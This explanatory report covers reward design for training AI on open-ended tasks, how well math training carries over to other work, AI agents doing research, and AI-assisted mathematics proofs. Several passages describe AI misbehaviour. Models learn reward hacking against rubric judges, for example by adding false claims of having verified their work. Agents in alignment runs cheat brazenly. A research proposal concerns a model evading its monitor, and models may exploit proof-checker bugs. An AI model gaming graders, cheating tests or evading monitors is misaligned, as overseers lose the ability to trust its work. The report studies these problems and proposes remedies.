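Suppose someone asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The rubric might have two essential criteria, warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and suggesting that she ask a pharmacist. Mentioning an alternative painkiller might be important, using plain language optional, and telling her to stop taking her tablets a pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9, so the total here is 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.9. An answer that meets both essential criteria and avoids the pitfall, but misses the other two criteria, earns 2.9/3.9, or about 0.74.

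The best results came from a slightly different version, in which the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single mark from 1 to 10. Compared with training on marks from a judge without a rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test. The HealthBench gain is less certain because gpt-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to write what that judge marks highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is firmer evidence because that test is multiple choice.

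Reference answers also help. In a separate comparison on 1,000 of the HealthBench conversations, training without a rubric or a reference answer gave a score of 23.9%. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer raised the score to 32.0%, and rubrics based on reference answers raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics that people wrote did no better, at 34.8%. A question that nobody has answered has no reference answer, so the most relevant figure for frontier science is 32.0%, which is still clearly better than 23.9%.

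Exact checks can also cover part of an answer. For a question about a chart, for example, a program can check the number even if it can't check the explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an exact check for each grading criterion where possible and a judge model otherwise. They hid the correct answer from the model that extracted the number from each response, so that it couldn't copy the correct answer by mistake. Across 15 tests involving images, average scores were about one to two points higher than after training on exact checks of the final answer alone.

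*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach for small web applications. A program in the wrong format or with faulty code earned no reward, and one that would fail when run earned 0.1. Only a working program could earn more than 0.2, and its score depended on how many of the user's requirements it met. The model passed 41.25% of the tasks on the MiniAppBench test, up from about 27% before reinforcement learning. Many scientific tasks probably have a similar mix of parts that a program can check and parts that need judgement.

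### How reward gaming arises

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses reward gaming by treating a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. The biases might favour long answers, flattery or claims by the model that it has checked its own work. Noise raises some scores and lowers others, so it tends to cancel out over many attempts, while a bias always pushes scores in the same direction.

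Even a small bias in the judge can have a large effect on training. Suppose a model writes eight answers that all deserve 0.60, and four of them end with a claim that the model has verified every statement. The judge gives those four 0.65 because of the claim. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so under the GRPO formula the four answers with the claim have an advantage of +1 and the other four have −1. Training would therefore teach the model to add the claim. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would still be +1 and −1 if the bias were a tenth as large. In practice the answers would also differ in quality, which dilutes the effect. But as the model improves and its answers become equally good, more of the remaining differences in score come from bias.

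Yu and colleagues point out that a judge's mistakes make the results less accurate when it only tests a finished model, but when the judge supplies the reward during training, the model can exploit its consistent mistakes.

A perfect judge wouldn't solve the problem, because the rubric may leave something out. The ibuprofen rubric has no criterion for length or relevance, so a model could learn to list every painkiller and every side effect in each answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this kind of failure. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model to the original model, but similar judges comparing the answers without the rubric preferred the original. Using stronger judges to apply the rubric reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

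*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for reward gaming during training by scoring the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the model is probably learning to game the training judge. A judge that is always a little too generous can't cause this pattern, because its scores would just be higher throughout. The stronger judge is only the best available estimate of quality, so this method would miss a bias that both judges share.

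Researchers have tried several remedies. One is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model never trains on the same target twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a judge model lists the differences between two answers and then writes criteria for comparing that pair, while exact checks handle requirements such as word limits. These methods make gaming harder, but a laboratory can repair only the faults it knows about.

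### How well the substitutes work

Motwani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories. They first showed how a model learns to game a fixed target. When they trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell. With a full but fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve.

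The method relies on the idea that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs. A story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. The researchers began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carried half the weight and the earlier ones shared the rest, so the target changed before the model could exploit it for long. The stories continued to improve for more than 1,000 steps.

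This experiment has unusually good evidence of success, because people judged the results. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Judge models were less consistent. On one test, GPT-5.2 gave the original model's stories an average mark of 45.4 and the trained model's 50.1. Claude 4.5 Opus marked the trained model's stories slightly lower, at 40.0 compared with 40.8, but chose the trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons.

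The trained model was still far from superhuman. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, its stories beat those of a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family without this training only 27.9% of the time. That was up from 1.8% before training, but using a larger model would have helped more.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, used a reward that doesn't depend on the answer at all. Their method splits a model's written reasoning into steps and groups similar ones together, such as steps that plan, calculate or check. It then draws a network in which two groups have a link if a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

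R = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

where C measures how often two neighbours of a group are also neighbours of each other, and L is the average number of links on the shortest route between two groups. If three groups all have links to one another, then C = 1 and L = 1, and the reward is 1, the highest possible. If four groups form a simple chain, then C = 0 and L ≈ 1.67, and the reward is only about 0.38. The method therefore favours reasoning that moves back and forth between a few kinds of step, because earlier studies had found that such patterns tend to go with correct answers.

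After this training, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 29.9 to 40.3 on WildBench, a test of varied requests from real users, with GPT-4o as the judge. When Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with newer judges, the gain was 4.93 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.36 with Claude 5 Sonnet, compared with 10.35 originally. The judges use the scale differently, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the model's score rose with all three. A rival method that learned from human preferences scored slightly higher than the original model with GPT-4o as the judge, but almost 8 points lower with Claude 5 Sonnet.

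WildBench is also only partly open-ended, because it includes mathematics and programming tasks, which a program could often have checked. Much of the overall gain came from these two categories. Mathematics improved by 11.4 points and programming by 15.3, compared with 6.0 for creative writing and 4.8 for requests for information.

| Experiment | What supplied the reward | Result | Who or what measured it |
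|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, medicine | gpt-4o-mini with a rubric | Up to 31% better than without a rubric | gpt-4o-mini, with doctors' rubrics |
| Gunjal and colleagues, science | gpt-4o-mini with a rubric | Up to 7% better than without a rubric | Multiple-choice answers |
| Motwani and colleagues, stories | A copy of the original model | Preferred to the original 70.5% of the time | Professional annotators |
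| Motwani and colleagues, health | A copy of the original model | 14.6% better than the original | A judge model |
| Wang and colleagues, open requests | The shape of the reasoning | From 29.9 to 40.3 | GPT-4o |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | The shape of the reasoning | From 64.5 to 72.2 | Exact answers |

In mathematics, rewarding the shape of the reasoning worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, which raised the average score to 71.7. This is evidence against Wei's claim, since it suggests that an exact check was hardly necessary. The most likely explanation is the one Yue and colleagues gave for ordinary reinforcement learning, that a small model can already solve many of these problems some of the time, so any reward that favours careful reasoning makes it solve them more often. The method worked less well on another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, raising its score from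 18.7 to 20.7, while training on correct answers raised it to 23.3. A reward like this is even less likely to be enough for problems that a model can't yet solve, because well-organised reasoning can still be wrong.

### Whether practice in mathematics carries over

A laboratory could rely much less on fallible judges if training a model on checkable tasks also made it better at everything else. Amodei says this carry-over is already substantial. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on his interview, mostly agrees but adds that models do less well on tasks outside their training.

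*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most direct tests of this. The researchers trained several versions of the same 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. One version was trained on competition mathematics with an exact check, and another on ordinary conversation with scores from a reward model. They then tested both on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests.

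| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MATH500 (exact answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 26.5 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics, exact check | 29.9 | 64.2 | 79.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 61.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 |

On AlpacaEval, practising mathematics therefore produced about 45% of the gain that practising conversation did, and on Arena-Hard about 71%. The carry-over is substantial, as Amodei says, but far from complete. The shares were no higher for the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters, at about 43% and 59%. These results don't suggest that the gap closes as models grow, though two small models can't establish a trend.

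Yin and colleagues also provide some evidence on Amodei's argument that breadth is what matters. When they replaced competition mathematics with checkable questions from many subjects, mostly in science and engineering, the model's AlpacaEval score rose only from 29.9 to 35.1, and its Arena-Hard score from 64.2 to 65.9. An earlier model, General-Reasoner, was trained on 46 times as many such questions but scored lower, at 30.3 and 65.0. Training on more checkable questions, even from more subjects, didn't substitute for practice on open-ended requests. But Amodei has in mind a much wider range of tasks, including long ones that involve using software.

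These figures may overstate the carry-over, because the base model hadn't yet learned to behave as an assistant and part of its improvement may have come from learning to answer a request at all. They may also understate it, because the reward model and the judge may share biases that have little to do with quality, which would favour the version trained on conversation. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the two versions in the same order but scored both much lower on AlpacaEval, giving 21.9 to the version trained on conversation and 8.9 to the one trained on mathematics. The researchers didn't report this judge's score for the base model.

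Training on conversation also improved mathematics. The version trained on conversation was never given a correct answer, yet it did almost as well on MATH500 as the version trained on mathematics. On harder competition problems, the version trained on mathematics with an exact check did slightly better, with 14.3% correct compared with 11.7%. Training on mathematics first and then on conversation gave the best MATH500 score, 83.2, so a laboratory should probably use both.

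How a model learns mathematics also affects how well it does other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, either by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate a stronger model's solutions. They tested it on four tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage and following instructions. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 45.7 to 53.2, while imitation lowered it to 29.0 or less. About 60% of the improvement came from a single test, on which the base model had scored only 10%. The score for following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. All four tests can be scored for accuracy, so the experiment shows that training on mathematics can improve a model at other tasks, but it does not test whether this extends to tasks without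 a checker.

The same is true of most research on carry-over. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved a small model's results in algebra by 21.8%, even though it remained poor at the games. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared four areas, including mathematics, code and database queries, and found that training in one area improved results in another for nine of the twelve pairs. Training on mathematics improved results in every other area, while training on database queries made results in mathematics slightly worse.

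The studies disagree about whether training on mathematics improves programming. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helps with puzzles but often makes a model worse at programming. Yin and colleagues found that programming improved, with one score rising from 58.5 to 82.9 after training on mathematics alone. The studies used different models and methods, so mathematics training may improve another skill in one model but not in another.

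*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) provides the most discouraging evidence for frontier science. Practice in other areas improved models' performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, but did little for logic puzzles, simulations and tables, which are rarer. In mathematics and code, it helped much more with easy problems than hard ones, and the researchers concluded that advanced skill depends on practice in the area itself. If large models behave the same way, practice elsewhere will give a model basic competence in a new science, but the laboratory training it will still need a way to score attempts at the hardest problems in that science.

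## How well AI does open-ended research and judges what is worth doing

If advanced skill depends on practice in the subject itself, AI research should be one of the sciences where models do best. The frontier laboratories know the subject, they want to automate it, and most of its experiments run on computers they already have. They have also begun to publish how much of their research their models can do, so AI's ability to do whole research tasks is best measured in this field.

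### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their daily work to coding agents, models that can write programs, run them and act on the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, estimates that in October the agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes the figures.

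These tasks were real work that researchers chose to delegate, so the figures are more relevant than a test score but harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier post in the series, explains how the company scored tasks up to July. An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure when it could determine the outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and left out those with an uncertain outcome. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The unclear tasks are probably also the hardest to check, so a rate like this mostly describes checkable work.

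OpenAI updated the method for November, and warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and easy tasks go from a quarter of the total to three-quarters, the overall success rate rises from 22.5% to 47.5% although the agents are no better. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore produce almost exactly the rise OpenAI reported. But the September post describes a shift towards higher-level and longer tasks, which would mean the doubling understates how much the agents improved. A shift towards harder tasks seems more likely, since people tend to delegate more to an assistant that has done well.

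Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run models and serve them to users. Programmers can test such code, so success must depend on more than whether the work can be checked. Part of the gap may be due to how often training runs have problems. If four in five had none, an agent that never reported a problem would be right 80% of the time.

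The success rates also don't cover deciding which tasks to do. In its September post, OpenAI used a scheme from Epoch AI to divide AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data also needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that humans remain central to AI development.

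Researchers value the agents anyway. In a survey in the November report, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep them. It is harder to say how much the agents speed up AI progress as a whole. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying this. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times, and they guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

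### Ten problems with a score

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, one of the strongest results for AI agents doing research. They gave agents ten alignment failures to fix in a small open model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A benchmark measured how severe each failure was. The agents devised ways to reduce each failure, tested them and used the results to choose what to try next.

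The agents improved the target score for all ten failures without making the models less capable. The researchers also gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap, compared with 20% for the people. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't help.

The agents do not appear to have achieved this by gaming the benchmark. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not seen, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The comparison with people is less certain, because eight hours is a short time to develop a training method. Much of the agents' advantage may also have come from testing more ideas rather than having better ones, though this distinction hardly matters to a laboratory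 that only wants the failure fixed.

Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a similar win in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* on a single open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. In both studies, people had already chosen the problem and built the measure of success, which is much of what a senior researcher does.

Agents can also raise a score in ways that defeat its purpose. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies from the organisation Arcadia Impact. The agents sometimes cheated brazenly, and they often misunderstood the spirit of the task when the score stood in for a broader question. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong idea of what had happened. An agent that does months of work in a few days may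 therefore leave people a lot to check.

### Six days on an open question

A better test of open-ended research is to give an agent a question and let it decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran such tests, which they call shadow evaluations, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They found two AI papers that were finished but unpublished, so no model could have seen the results, and asked the authors for their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer the questions and write their own papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

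The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them quickly after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. AI reviewers raised many of the same problems that the human reviewers later did, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

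Some of these failures could happen in any research group, but a good supervisor would have stepped in early. They also seem to have more to do with judgement than with technical skill. The agents had ideas and could run experiments, but they could not tell whether a negative result came from a bad idea or bad data.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own approach, which might have led them to prefer it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that members of the team are known for a particular position in the debate about superintelligence. They brought in collaborators with other views, who disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just stuck with an early conclusion. Some of the failures may come from the software that handles the model's notes, time and reviews.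 If so, a laboratory might fix them without a better model, much as OpenAI's adapted set-up raised its score on ARC-AGI-3.

Kirgis and colleagues also explain why the gap matters even if agents are very fast at everything else. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and agents can do five of those weeks' work 100 times faster. The project still takes just over five weeks, so it is only about twice as fast. In computing, this limit is called Amdahl's law. In September, OpenAI similarly predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up a growing share of researchers' time.

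### Choosing between two proposals

In August, Anthropic published a second study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), on whether a model can recognise a good research proposal. The study started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for an AI safety fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred what questions might have motivated these, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. One of the new proposals was about whether an AI system could evade its monitor more easily if it could observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

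Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience marked the proposals from 1 to 5. At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another shared that preference only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their marks. When they were strongly confident in a revised judgement, researchers outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from such judgements, keeping only pairs of proposals whose marks differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

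The best of the 19 models they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. If each pair counts as one independent question, the 95% interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.10

or about 50% to 70%. At the bottom of that range, the model is tossing a coin. The human figure is uncertain too, because it rests on 85 pairs, and the same formula gives about 68% to 86%. The true intervals are probably wider, since the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, and some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. If the 92 pairs carry only as much information as 50 independent ones, the model's interval runs from 46% to 74%.

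Picking the best of 19 models also tends to overstate how good it is. If all 19 had preferences unrelated to the experts' and to one another's, the top scorer would be expected to get about 60% by luck. One good reason to think Fable 5 was more than lucky is that its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it marked proposals one at a time. None of the other 18 models scored clearly above chance.

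Those 18 include Anthropic's Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5. A newer model can also be weak at the more everyday judgement of what a user wants. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. Mowshowitz finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

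### Why models do badly at this

AI laboratories may simply not have trained models to judge research proposals. Baig and colleagues found that models focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even when told not to. This may be a side effect of laboratories rewarding models so heavily for following users' requests. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so this amounts to about three more correct choices. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, although order has no bearing on which proposal is better.

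Training data for this would not be especially expensive. Four researchers marked each set of five questions, and each spent 90 minutes reading and an hour in discussion. The 45 questions took about 90 hours of expert time in total and produced 92 usable pairs. At an hour per pair and $200 an hour, 10,000 pairs would cost $2 million. Motwani and colleagues' short-story experiment suggests that a model can improve at a task even when experts often disagree about it.

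But if laboratories trained a model on these labels, it would learn what ten fairly junior researchers prefer after a brief look. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* made this objection, and added that the models had no web search and wrote out little reasoning. Each question had three proposals, and the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Someone choosing a four-month project would normally think about it for longer.

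Agreement between researchers gives a rough idea of how good the labels are. Suppose every pair has a right answer, each researcher finds it with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²

For this to equal 0.77, p must be about 0.87, so even a perfect judge would match the labels only 87% of the time. For the original 53% agreement, p is only about 0.62. But it is generous to assume that experts make mistakes independently. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that human researchers share systematic biases, and so do AI agents with the same weights and training data. A model trained to agree with experts would inherit the errors those experts share, and testing it against more experts of the same kind would not reveal them.

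More careful reading would remove only some of the disagreement. When Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions, they traced 32% of disagreements to a misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and experiments could settle many of those. A further 21% arose because the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. A laboratory can train a model to weigh these factors in one particular way, but someone has to decide whose priorities the model should follow.

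Models do much better when a number measures the result of their judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and tests the last two. The model receives one of eight open-ended AI research tasks and decides which experiment to run. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs it and reports back, so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. The model then decides what to try next. If it reaches an expert's score with half the computing power the expert used for experiments, its taste counts as twice as good as the expert's.

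Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as good as that standard, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage over the best expert could be small. By this measure, frontier models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

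The scores themselves grew more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because extra experiments usually bring smaller and smaller improvements. If doubling the computing power adds only two points to a score, a model that scores two points higher counts as twice as good.

The contrast with *TASTE* suggests that models are good at some kinds of research judgement and weak at others. The best model is now at least as good as experts at deciding which experiment to run next on a fixed problem. Models do little better than chance at choosing which problem to work on, which has no comparable score. Laboratories can reward a model for the first skill but have not found a reliable reward for the second. This fits Wei's argument about checking better than the idea that training on checkable tasks gives a model good judgement everywhere.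 The models of mid-2026 are far better at checkable tasks than those of 2025, but they still didn't match the experts' choices. Nobody has carried out the proposals in *TASTE*, however, so the experts' choices may have been poor and some of the models' choices better.

One way to avoid asking experts is to look at how published papers fared. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* (Mahajan et al., 2025) ranks papers by how fast they gather citations, so a paper that gains 10 every three months ranks above one that gains 5. A model then has to predict which approaches did well. Such data exist for every science and cost almost nothing, so a laboratory could train a model on millions of papers. But papers also gain citations for fashionable topics, famous authors and useful software, and a paper that opens a new field may go unread for years. Choices like Laughlin's would be hard to learn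 from citations if most highly cited papers are competent work on popular subjects.

Carrying out both proposals and comparing the results would be a more direct test, and cheap AI researchers make it more practical. If agents can complete a small study for a few hundred dollars, a laboratory could run thousands of rejected proposals along with the accepted ones and train a model to predict which would succeed. Someone would still have to define success, and a proposal about risks from future AI systems may produce no result to compare for years. People would also need to be able to trust the agents' results. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight cases in which scientists used agents to update ageing research programs. In those cases, much of the work moved from writing code to checking the results.

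## What AI has done in mathematics and theoretical physics

Computers can do much of the checking in mathematics but usually not in theoretical physics, although a well-posed physics calculation still has a right answer that experts can agree on. Both fields suit the laboratories' training methods unusually well, so the 2026 results in these fields are the best evidence for the training claim. Several of these results also led to disputes over credit, which help show how much of the work people did.

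### Navier–Stokes

For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law at every point:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (a measure of internal friction) and f any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could show whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. Blow-up can happen in a much simpler equation. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x², then x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. In a fluid, viscosity works against blow-up by smoothing out the motion.

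The prize rules let the solver apply an outside force, but it must be smooth. Without that condition the problem would be easy, because one could pick a flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equation and calculate the force needed to produce it. Normally that force is not smooth. The hard part is finding such a flow for which the large terms in the equation cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

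Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the strategy to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. While most of their colleagues used computer simulations with strict error limits, they worked by pure analysis, stacking infinitely many well-behaved flows into a cascade that blows up. By 2023 this worked for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but the force applied to the fluid was still too rough.

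According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September 2026 that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, so they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents tried to prove that flows stay smooth, while others looked for blow-up. Nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved more agents onto it and gave them the Euler proof. They also used the company's coding agent, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

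The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and found a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem. At the $15 per million tokens that Mechanize used in its estimates, that would cost just under $2 million, which fits the "millions of dollars" that executives mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

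OpenAI does not report giving the agents a mathematical strategy, but the agents could read a saved copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine found that the proof relies heavily on the work from Madrid. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, was thrilled by the solution and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Córdoba said in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that he and his colleague were "a little bit in shock".

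The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had spent most of a year on related problems using several companies' models. Twelve hours before OpenAI announced its result, they announced a Lean-checked proof of blow-up for the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster had been putting the project's drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and says he got no answer (Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

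This affects how much credit the agents deserve for what they did by themselves, but even on the reading least favourable to OpenAI, they deserve a good deal for completing a step that nobody else had. Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the two mathematicians announced a stronger result than OpenAI's on 20 November. Hardly anyone noticed, because Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

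### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. It states that wherever this function equals zero, the real part of s is 1/2, apart from some well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This is a statement about prime numbers in disguise. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many primes there are up to any number x, and if the hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,657 the estimate is wrong by less than

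√x ln x / 8π

Up to one million, for example, the formula gives about 78,628 primes and the true number is 78,498. The error is about 130, which is within the limit of about 550. Anyone with a computer can confirm this for a million, and the hypothesis implies that the error also stays within its limit for numbers far too large to check.

Anthropic had asked Claude to attempt the problem in the summer. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question about the zeta function, and Anthropic called that progress an unintended by-product of the request. In August, Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier, which was reasonable at the time.

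Alpöge chose the problem long before he had AI to help him. As a student, he planned to spend decades preparing for it. He also supplied the opening strategy. In a simplified setting, he had an easy proof of a famous weaker result that used two very different ideas, one of them new, and he steered the work towards the matching situation in the full problem. The argument builds on Stepanov's proof of a similar statement for function fields, which resemble the whole numbers but are easier to handle. Stepanov's method depends on counting how many times over a function equals zero at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof imitates this count with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, which come from another part of number theory. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, or 1,000 links for a sum up to a million.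 Alpöge counts tens of such contributions from Claude and says that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

Nobody else saw the collaboration, so this division of credit rests on his word. He works for Anthropic, which benefits from praise of Claude, but he is also giving up credit for the most famous result in his field, which few mathematicians would do lightly.

A week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035, according to a comment by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He adds that after earlier successes one could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That explanation is much harder to believe for the Riemann hypothesis,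 the problem people had named in advance most often. In Cambridge, the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk about the proof to a packed lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### What a Lean check settles

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper, so mathematicians had to decide whether to believe a proof that none of them had read. A week earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had explained why AI-written Lean code needs extra tests. Lean had recently contained a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false proof, and a model trained to get proofs accepted may exploit such a bug. The code may also prove something other than what its title suggests. If a file defined "prime" to mean "odd number" somewhere in its first million lines, Lean would correctly accept a proof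 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, although mathematicians have been trying to prove the real statement for well over a century.

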